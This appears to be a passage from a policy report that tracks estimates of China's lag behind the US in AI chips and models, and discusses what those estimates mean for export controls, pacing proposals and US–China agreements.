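This doesn't refute the 20-year figure, because that was how long China would need to catch up without foreign technology, and China never lost access to all of it. If China has to build its own lithography machines, 20 years from 2023 looks reasonable and falls within Low and colleagues' range for Chinese EUV machines. But the claim that Chinese AI as a whole would fall decades behind now looks badly wrong, since Chinese firms' total compute is only about two years behind America's.

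Liu also mentioned two Chinese-designed AI chips that people believed could outperform Nvidia's A100. TSMC had suspended their production after the October 2022 rules. So even when "decades behind" was in the headlines, Chinese chip designers were close to Nvidia on paper but had trouble finding a factory to make their chips.

### Raimondo and the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. In April 2024 Lesley Stahl asked her about the phone's processor on *60 Minutes*. Raimondo replied that the export controls were working because the chip was "not nearly as good" as American ones and was "years behind what we have in the United States". The transcript, CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024), shows that Stahl then asked whether "we" meant Taiwan and Raimondo answered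 "Fair".

The remark was true, since TSMC had started making 7 nm chips in volume more than five years before the phone came out. But "years" could equally have described a lag of two years or ten.

Raimondo's inference was weaker. Her department enforced the controls, so she had an interest in showing that they worked, and she cited a lag as proof that the controls had caused a delay. If SMIC would have stayed as far behind TSMC without the controls as it was in 2019, the controls account for only about a quarter of the lag.

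The same chip could also be used as evidence that the controls had failed. *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'* (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024), a report on the interview, describes 7 nm as "generations ahead" of where the US had hoped to stop China. The 2022 rules had set the limit at 16 or 14 nm. SMIC was well behind TSMC but well past the American limit, so whether the controls seemed to be working depended on which one a speaker used for comparison.

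### About two years, according to everyone

In June 2025, several people with very different interests gave similar figures for AI chips.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that China's AI models were three to six months behind. The White House then clarified that China's AI chips were one to two years behind, Swarajya (2025) reported. In a Bloomberg interview that month, Sacks said China was one and a half to two years behind in chip design. The Japan Times reported this estimate as at most two years. Sacks also said that Huawei was moving fast to catch up and that China had become good at evading the controls. The administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule the month before, and a short lag helped to justify looser limits.

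Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Chinese state media that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones, but that connecting many of them could make up for it. According to Swarajya, he said Huawei was spending more than $25 billion a year to close the gap. Ren had reason to overstate the chips' quality so that customers would trust them, but also to understate it, because boasting could bring tighter controls.

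Huang agreed with Ren. "Our technology is a generation ahead of theirs," he said of Huawei at the VivaTech conference in Paris, where he also warned that the restrictions could cause America to lose its lead, as 3DTested reported.

Nvidia's main generations had come out two years apart, so "a generation" and "up to two years" were nearly the same claim. Both were somewhat too generous to Huawei. The Ascend 910C was about a third as fast as Nvidia's B200, and Nvidia's previous generation had been 2.3 times slower than the B200. The gap in generations was therefore:

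ln 3 / ln 2.3 = 1.3

The two-year figure was also too short on every measure of the 910C, though not by much on the most favourable ones. Heim's estimate of about four years, also from 2025, has held up better.

Sacks's claim that Huawei was catching up fast has held up less well. Huawei's next chip after the 910C, the Ascend 950, was slower. The 910C had used dies made by TSMC, so it was a poor guide to what Huawei could do with Chinese factories.

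The length of a "generation" also changes. McGuire points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Nvidia now releases new chips every year instead of every two. A company that stayed one generation behind Nvidia would go from being two years behind to one.

### "Nanoseconds behind"

Huang had already played down the gap in April 2025, when he said that China was "not behind" in AI and then that it might be "right behind", according to Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI*. He made his best-known remark about it on the BG2 podcast in September, when he mocked the usual estimates, as quoted in Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us*: "Is it two years? Three years? Come on. They're nanoseconds behind us."

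It isn't clear what Huang was measuring. Windows Central took his "nanoseconds" remark to be about China's AI, while ChinaTalk took it to be about chipmaking. For AI models, it exaggerated a claim Sacks had also made, that the gap was only months. For chips, it was wrong even as a figure of speech, because Huang was dismissing two years as too long and no measure of the 910C gave a lag of less than two years. It also contradicted his own statement in June that Huawei was a generation behind.

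McGuire called the remark "patently false". He calculated from Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia's output of computing power.

He also had a good explanation for why such claims had become common. Under Biden, the US set a fixed limit on the chips that companies could sell to China, so they gained little by praising Chinese ones. By autumn 2025, as McGuire described it, the policy was to allow chips only slightly better than China's best, so Nvidia could hope to sell better chips if Huawei's seemed better.

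Nvidia had a large financial interest in selling chips to China. On an earnings call in 2025, Huang complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). That October, he lamented that Nvidia had lost its 95 per cent market share there (Fortune, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). The US government later acquired a financial interest too, negotiating a 25 per cent share of the revenue when it allowed H200 sales in December 2025 (ChinaTechNews, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, 2026).

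McGuire, who had worked on the controls in government, erred in the other direction. In the same interview he was inclined to trust the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025, and thought a press report implying 300,000 supported it. Huawei shipped about 812,000. He also let the interviewer round the output of China's other AI chip designers down to zero, although they shipped about half of the country's AI chips that year. He forecast that Huawei would first match the H100 in late 2027, which would put it five years behind. That lag may prove slightly too long, because Huawei has since moved the faster Ascend 960 to early 2027.

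### Statements from 2026

In 2026, American officials were less willing to say how many years the lead was. Kessler's main claim that year was that "minimal" numbers of H200s had gone to China by July, which was easy to check and seems to have been right. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's edge. "That lead is not irreversible, it has to be sustained," he said, according to ABC News. He didn't say how long the lead was.

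Huang then turned from the quality of Chinese chips to whether China needed American ones. In May he said China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If he meant Chinese AI companies, market conditions soon contradicted the claim, as Huawei could not meet demand and H200 servers sold at inflated prices. Huang also said China had "more than ample" technology for national security purposes. That could be true, since armed forces need far less compute than a country's whole AI industry, but there are no public figures to test it.

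He also said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei and told investors to expect nothing from H200 sales there, Ofonagoro reports in *Jensen Huang*. But IDC put Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026. The remark looks more accurate as a forecast, because Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November.

On another podcast, Huang argued that China could catch up in AI even with inferior chips because of its "abundant energy" and "large pool of AI researchers", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be 'horrible'*. This position seems more defensible than the "nanoseconds" claim because it separates the gap in chips from the gap in AI.

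Chinese executives tended to be more modest about Chinese chips than Huang was. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said one Nvidia chip was worth four of Huawei's. If he meant Nvidia's B300, from 2025, the fourfold gap equals 2.9 years of Nvidia's past progress, which puts Huawei about four years behind at the end of 2026. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. Liang was explaining DeepSeek's prospects to its investors, so he had less reason than most to flatter Huawei. Iluvatar CoreX's claim to have beaten the H200 "on selected metrics" is much less useful, because the company chose the metrics.

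### Huang's testimony in December 2026

In the first week of December, Congress questioned Huang about how Nvidia's chips had reached China.

In his written statement to two House committees on 1 December, Jensen Huang repeated the argument that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei gain scale, according to Curi's *Willful blindness* (2026). Two days later, in his statement to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he set out the principle that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. This sounds like Sullivan's aim but asks for much less, because any lead, however small, would satisfy it. Huang gave the committee no estimate of China's lag in that statement.

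In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Under oath he no longer denied that smuggling occurred, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that he told the Senate he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China.

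Smuggled chips made up somewhere between a sixth and a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, so leaving them out changes estimates of the lag. Huang's denial of smuggling made China's supply look smaller and the gap larger, while his "nanoseconds" remark made the gap look smaller. Both remarks helped the case for letting Nvidia sell to China.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Neither of his remarks was a sound basis for an estimate, whether or not he believed them.

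### The main estimates and their outcomes

The table includes analysts' estimates for comparison. The last column gives the position in December 2026.

| Date | Source | What was measured | Figure | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Consultant quoted by Liu | Catch-up time without foreign technology | At least 20 years | Untested, because foreign tools kept arriving |
| January 2024 | Gelsinger, Intel | Lag of China's chip industry | About 10 years | Too long for SMIC's process, too short for lithography |
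| April 2024 | Raimondo, Commerce Department | Lag of a Huawei phone chip | "Years" | True, but would fit almost any lag |
| August 2024 | ITIF | Lag in manufacturing logic chips | About 5 years | Held up |
| December 2024 | Fouquet, ASML | Effect of the EUV ban | 10–15 years | Can't be judged before 2034 if it was a catch-up time |
| 2025 | Heim, RAND | Lag of Huawei's AI chips | About 4 years | Held up |
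| June 2025 | Kessler, Commerce Department | Huawei's capacity to make AI chips in 2025 | At most 200,000 | Huawei shipped 812,000, some with foreign dies |
| June 2025 | White House | Lag of China's AI chips | 1–2 years | Too short |
| June 2025 | Sacks, White House | Lag in chip design | 1.5–2 years | Slightly too short on paper, and the lag in speed has since grown |
| June 2025 | Ren, Huawei, and Huang, Nvidia | Lag of Huawei's chips | One generation | Nearer 1.3 at the time |
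| September 2025 | Huang, Nvidia | Unclear | "Nanoseconds" | Wrong for chips |
| Autumn 2025 | McGuire | Lag when Huawei matches the H100 | 5 years, in late 2027 | Likely to be between 4 and 5 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Lag of Huawei's chips until at least 2030 | 3–4 years | Too early to say, though the 950's arithmetic is already about 5 years behind |

### How much of the fall was real?

The headline figure fell from at least 20 years in early 2023 to at most two in June 2025. Gelsinger's figure of ten years and ITIF's of five lie between them.

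The initial fall from 20 years to ten is hard to interpret because the two numbers measure different things. The 20 years was the time China would need to catch up, assuming it lost foreign technology, whereas Gelsinger's ten years was the lag of an industry that was still buying it. The forecasters overestimated how completely the controls would cut China off, but the two numbers would differ even if everyone had agreed on the facts.

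The next five years of the drop, from ten to five, were mostly a real correction. Gelsinger and ITIF both estimated how far behind China was at the time, and ITIF explicitly disputed Gelsinger's figure. SMIC didn't introduce a new process in the seven months between the two estimates, so the number fell because ITIF read the evidence better, not because China had advanced. The estimates still aren't fully comparable, because Gelsinger was talking about the whole industry and ITIF's five years covered only logic chip manufacturing.

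The last three years of the drop, from five to two, came from switching from estimates for manufacturing to estimates for design. ITIF's report had put Chinese firms about two years behind in designing logic chips and five years behind in making them. Ten months later, Sacks said "one and a half to two years", which was roughly ITIF's figure for design. Comparing his figure with the older ones for manufacturing would wrongly suggest that China had gained three years on the US in less than one.

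### Which statements could anyone check?

Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips was the most useful official statement of the period, although it was the furthest from the shipment figures. He named a company, a product, a quantity and a year, so anyone could compare his figure with IDC's count a few months after the year ended. The only ambiguity was whether he included chips with foreign dies.

A claim about the present lag can be checked if the speaker names the product and the measure. The estimate of "one to two years" for AI chips was specific enough to check, and it proved too short. Sacks's claim about "design" was vaguer, because a finished chip's performance also depends on the factory that made it. A claim about "China" or "AI" in general is nearly impossible to refute, because the speaker can always switch to another measure.

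Predictions that China will take ten years or more to catch up may be precise, but by the time anyone can check them, the policy they supported will be long past. It is better to check their assumptions early. By the end of 2023, for example, it was already clear that China had not lost access to foreign machines.

### Large and small numbers on both sides

Supporters of the controls have cited a large lag as evidence that the controls work, as Raimondo did, and a small or shrinking lag as a reason not to relax them. Kessler made both arguments in one hearing, the first with his figure of 200,000 chips and the second with his warning that China was "catching up quickly".

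Opponents of the controls have been equally flexible in how they describe China's lag. Huang used "nanoseconds" to suggest that restrictions were pointless and "a generation ahead" to suggest that restrictions would waste a valuable lead. One of the longest estimates, ten to fifteen years, came from the head of ASML, which loses sales because of the controls.

Each of these uses may be honest. A large lag could mean that the controls are working or that they are unnecessary, and a small one could mean that they have failed or that they need to be stricter. Choosing between those readings requires an estimate of what the lag would have been without the controls, which none of these speakers gave.

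## What the estimates imply for AI competition and governance

Chinese AI models are months behind American ones, although the chips China makes are years behind. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's seven months come from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model with ability C should score:

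1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results, so models that took different tests end up on one scale.

In its latest update, from May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the national gap. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has usually advanced 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The lag was shorter probably because the frontier had recently been moving faster.

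In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the lag to three to five months, and scaling01 used the Epoch index to estimate a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The result depends heavily on the test. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, K3 was only a month and a half behind. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it was still behind an American model from seven months earlier.

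scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese developers would need to reach the best American score of the time, that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The answer was nearly nine months after that model's April release for the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, and 11 months on the national trend. On the same trend lines, Chinese models never draw level, because the American ones keep improving. K3's lag of five months therefore went with an infinite catch-up time.

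Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best American score had risen to 174 by November, about 18 points above K3's estimated score. American models had passed K3's level in about February, so the lag would be roughly ten months in early December if K3 were still China's best model. Chinese companies have released other models since K3, so the true lag is probably shorter.

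Several reports in November warned of a lag of up to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls among the causes. The number seems to come from DeepSeek. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report in The Information that researchers there discussed the gap in October. They thought the gap, then three to six months, could widen to nine if American companies completely stopped Chinese ones from training on their models' outputs. Because that condition has nothing to do with chips, and the discussion took place before the US restricted rentals, it would be a mistake to count the extra months as a delay caused by export controls.

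### Why years of hardware become months of AI

A hardware lag counts back to a time when American companies also had worse training methods. Chinese developers can use today's.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a sevenfold gap is a hardware lag of 2.1 years. Suppose that better methods also triple what developers get out of each chip every year (an assumed figure), and that Chinese developers' methods are as good as American ones. The same gap then gives:

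model lag = ln 7 / ln(2.5 × 3) = 0.97 years

Improving methods alone would cut a two-year lag to less than one. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train individual models show the same effect:

| Model | Release | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, US) | March 2023 | 1 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 0.2 | 139 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 24 | 147 |
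| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 3 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | November 2025 | 0.2 | 145 |

DeepSeek-R1, released 22 months after GPT-4, easily beat it with a fifth of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the compute. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but even with a large error, the Chinese models would still appear to use compute efficiently.

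Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each word fragment, and on storing numbers with fewer bits (Chan 2026). American developers use both techniques too, but Chinese developers have less choice.

New methods also spread quickly. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, points out that companies learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's models. It doubts that Chinese developers are ahead in methods. Early reports that DeepSeek had trained a model for $6 million left out most of the company's spending, which later analysis put at about $1.6 billion.

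The second reason for the short lag is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have documented Chinese campaigns that used networks of accounts to collect such outputs. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Heim says he would expect a bigger gap without distillation. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. DeepSeek's researchers, who gave the only estimate in months, estimated that it shortens the lag by three to six months, which is about as long as the whole lag.

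Rented chips also help. Parekh reports that the vast majority of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were in data centres outside China and that they were vital to training K3. K3, the model that reduced the lag most in 2026, therefore depended on the kind of rental that the US restricted in November.

Concentrating chips in a few companies could shorten the lag further, but it seems to have contributed less so far. The AI Futures Project estimated that the US had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 per cent. No American company had more than about 15 per cent, so a single Chinese project with two-thirds of China's chips would have been close behind the largest American one. In the group's scenario, China starts such a project in 2026. A twofold gap between the largest American and Chinese projects would mean a model lag of four months under the formula above. But DeepSeek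 had barely 1 per cent of the world's chips, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for OpenAI, and Chinese companies are still competing with each other for supplies.

### What changes as training gets more expensive

Concentrating chips stops helping once all of a country's chips are in one place. Suppose a leading training run needs the equivalent of 100,000 H100s today and that this quadruples every year (both figures are hypothetical). Chinese firms should have the equivalent of about 4.4 million at the end of 2026, so one run would use 2 per cent of their compute. If their compute grew 1.6-fold a year, the share would be 14 per cent after two years and 36 per cent after three. A company that needed a third of its country's chips for one model would have to take them from other users.

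Renting chips works for training runs of any size, but only as long as the US allows it. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

Distillation is getting harder too. Chinese researchers say that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models give weaker answers to accounts suspected of distillation and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text. American companies can also keep their best models to themselves for longer. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release, while nobody outside could copy its answers. Because companies have their models before release, a lag measured between released models may be too short.

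More efficient training should be the least affected, since people can read research papers without chips or accounts. But developing new methods requires experiments, which need compute. The AI Futures Project therefore doubts that a large advantage in researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

### Where the shortage shows

If Heim is right that a country short of chips can still protect its biggest training runs, the shortage should first affect customer service and research. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

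Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that reduced access to compute could make a future model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, as Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Alibaba expects its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that customers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. The analyst expected start-ups such as Moonshot to suffer most because they would have to rent from their larger rivals.

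These companies had reasons to blame Washington for slower growth, and most of the effects they described have not happened yet. But their accounts fit the arithmetic better than the claim that a small model lag proves the controls have failed. A Chinese model can be five months behind US models on tests while its developer can run far fewer copies of it than US developers can run of theirs.

Chinese developers can avoid part of this problem by releasing open-weight models, which can win users abroad even if the developers lack the chips to serve them. A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model runs it on its own chips, which may well be American. Airbnb's customer service agent, for instance, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

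### Pacing: how much of the lead a wait would use

In 2026 the length of China's delay became important to a proposal for slowing AI down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep pace. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea within a day, and that two days earlier Huang had objected to slowing down.

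In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

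Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants safety talks with China while keeping the export controls in place. Rhodium Group reasons that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast it is developed, the US can safely slow down only if China does too.

The table shows what each wait would cost if American companies stood still and Chinese ones kept going at full speed.

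| American lead in models | Share of the lead used by one wait | Full waits the lead can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 49–74% | 1 or 2 |
| 7 months | 28–42% | 2 or 3 |
| 9 months | 22–33% | 3 or 4 |

None of these leads is long enough to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement doubles the compute gap in 2027. At the growth rates assumed above, a doubling adds ln 2 / ln 7.5 years, or about four months, to the model lag, which would allow one or two more waits.

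In one respect, the table probably overstates how much of their lead American companies would lose by waiting. They would still be improving their safety methods and perhaps training other models while they waited. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models through distillation, delaying the release of those models also delays the copies. Blocking distillation would lengthen the lead, but delaying a release would then no longer slow Chinese developers in this way.

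Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong. Croucher (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, arguing in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that the US should go faster when AI starts building AI.

### Timing: does the lead cover the right years?

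A US lead matters most when AI takes over much of AI research. The AI Futures Project expects this to happen in 2027 or 2028, and in its scenario, China is three to six months behind throughout that period.

Even a few months could then matter a great deal. In an extreme case the group modelled, AI systems increase the supply of research talent a thousandfold but speed up progress only 25-fold, because compute still limits experiments. At that speed, a company with a six-month head start would make as much progress before its rival began as it would in 12.5 years at the usual pace. If AI research only doubled in speed, the same head start would be equivalent to one year. The value of the lead therefore depends more on the speed-up, which nobody knows, than on whether the lead is four months or seven. Theft could also eliminate the lead, since a rival with a copy of the finished model wouldn't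 need to train its own.

The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement of chip controls will determine how long the American lead lasts. It expects a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, and a large lead in 2027 that lasts until 2035 or later if enforcement is strong. It also says China would be in a strong position if AI did not take over research until the 2030s.

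Its assumption that the US would have about five times China's compute through 2027 has held up, as Epoch AI's figures suggest a sevenfold lead. The forecasts for the 2030s are much weaker, because they depend on Chinese chipmaking machines that don't yet work.

Which controls are most useful also depends on when the critical period is expected. New limits on chipmaking machines would take effect too late for a critical period in 2027, so anyone who expects it then should worry about rentals, smuggling and chip sales. The machines matter most if the period is expected in 2035.

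### A one-year lead and a four-year lead

Imagine an official who wants American companies to spend one year in total on safety work before they let AI build its own successors.

If the US is four years ahead in models, it can delay its own by a year without consulting Beijing. It will still be three years ahead afterwards, and can probably license some chip sales to China as well. If the lead is only one year, the same delay would eliminate it. The US would then have to tighten export controls first, settle for a few delays of 60 to 90 days, or get China to accept a similar delay.

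A policymaker who reads that Huawei's chips are four years behind Nvidia's, and takes that as America's lead in AI, might conclude that the US can delay AI development by a year and stay ahead. If the US lead in models is actually seven months, that delay would leave the US five months behind.

Export controls on chipmaking machines mainly affect the chips that China will be able to make in the 2030s, so a seven-month lag between Chinese and US AI models would not show that the controls have achieved nothing.

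### Setting the limit by China's best chip

Export rules could also depend directly on the estimates. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" to the commerce secretary. It would allow sales only of chips that were at most marginally better than the best one China could make in commercial quantities. Many proposals had instead defined the limit relative to American chips, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's fourth-best.

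US intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year. The Commerce Department would then set limits on total processing performance, performance density, the speed of links between chips, and memory bandwidth. A second rule would cap China's total compute, from its own chips and those sold to it, at 10 per cent of America's. Cloud companies could rent chips to Chinese customers up to the same technical limit if they checked customers' identities and recorded what those customers ran.

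If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, Moolenaar's cap of 10 per cent of the US total would keep China's hardware ln 10 / ln 2.5, or 2.5 years, behind. China may already be at the cap. It has 14 per cent as much compute as the US, based on Epoch AI's shares of the compute added since 2022, or 9 to 10 per cent without smuggled chips. Moolenaar's formula doesn't mention smuggled chips, but a strict reading would leave little or no room for new sales.

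The technical limit would also be hard to set. Huawei's Ascend 910C contained foreign dies and memory, so officials would have to decide whether China could "make" it. If they counted only its successor, the Ascend 950, the limit on processing performance would fall by a third. The US licensed the H200 even though it has about twice the 950's processing performance, which is more than a marginal improvement.

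Any such rule depends on good estimates of Chinese production, and Moolenaar's letter relied on the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025, far fewer than Huawei shipped. The rule would also give Nvidia a reason to exaggerate the quality of Chinese chips, as McGuire had noticed. Its main advantage is that it compares exported chips with what China can make, since a chip that is old by American standards can still greatly help a country that can't make anything as good.

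### Is dependence worth more than delay?

Moolenaar hoped to limit China's compute while keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Huang puts much more weight on dependence. Rhodium Group says his side of the debate treats self-improving AI as another step in normal development. On that view, there is no short period in which a lead becomes decisive, so a one-year delay gains the US about a year. Tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance, and the US would lose the influence it gets from supplying China's compute.

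If progress is gradual, this is a reasonable trade. The US could watch what Chinese customers did with rented chips, earn money from the rentals and threaten to cut off access in a crisis. Chan, who supports selective controls, also thinks they slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. He adds that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about using AI throughout the economy, where a lag of a few months matters little.

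But the US can keep China dependent on American chips only if China is willing to buy them. Chan told Congress that Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and Kok and colleagues quote an analyst who put its share at 55 per cent in 2025. American controls caused much of the fall, but in 2026 the US offered the H200 and the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. The threat to cut off supplies also becomes weaker each time the US carries it out. After the November rule, the economist Tan Kong Yam said the lesson for China was that it couldn't depend on the goodwill of American business leaders.

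The evidence on gradual progress is mixed. Epoch AI's top score rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026, more than the usual 14 but far short of a 25-fold acceleration. Someone who expects such an acceleration soon should accept a large loss of sales and influence in exchange for a few months of delay, but someone who doesn't should prefer to keep them.

### What a shrinking lead does to agreements

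A country with a long lead can slow down alone and has little reason to bargain. As its lead shrinks, an agreement becomes more valuable because slowing down alone carries a greater risk of being overtaken.

China has the opposite incentives. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up soon, a limit on AI development now would keep them in second place. A mutual limit looks better to them if they expect a chip shortage to put them further behind, since it would also hold back the US. This is the best argument that export controls could help bring about an agreement, but it holds only if Beijing thinks the controls will last and that it could get something for signing.

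Amodei's September essay asked the US not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and also called for global coordination. Beijing's first response was to dismiss the plan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. It is hard for China to accept an offer to slow down together from someone who also wants to keep it short of chips. The AI Futures Project favours strict enforcement if the race continues, but would rather the two countries stopped racing. It suggests that an administration on good terms with Beijing use the goodwill to negotiate a treaty. The two governments have taken steps towards something smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

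A short lag also creates dangers for both countries. When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, anyone can use the same abilities without the closed model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that defenders against cyberattacks have only a short time to prepare, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. China's companies and ministries are as exposed to such attacks as America's. But an agreement to hold back dangerous open-weight models would burden China more, because its developers rely on open releases to reach users they don't have the chips to serve.
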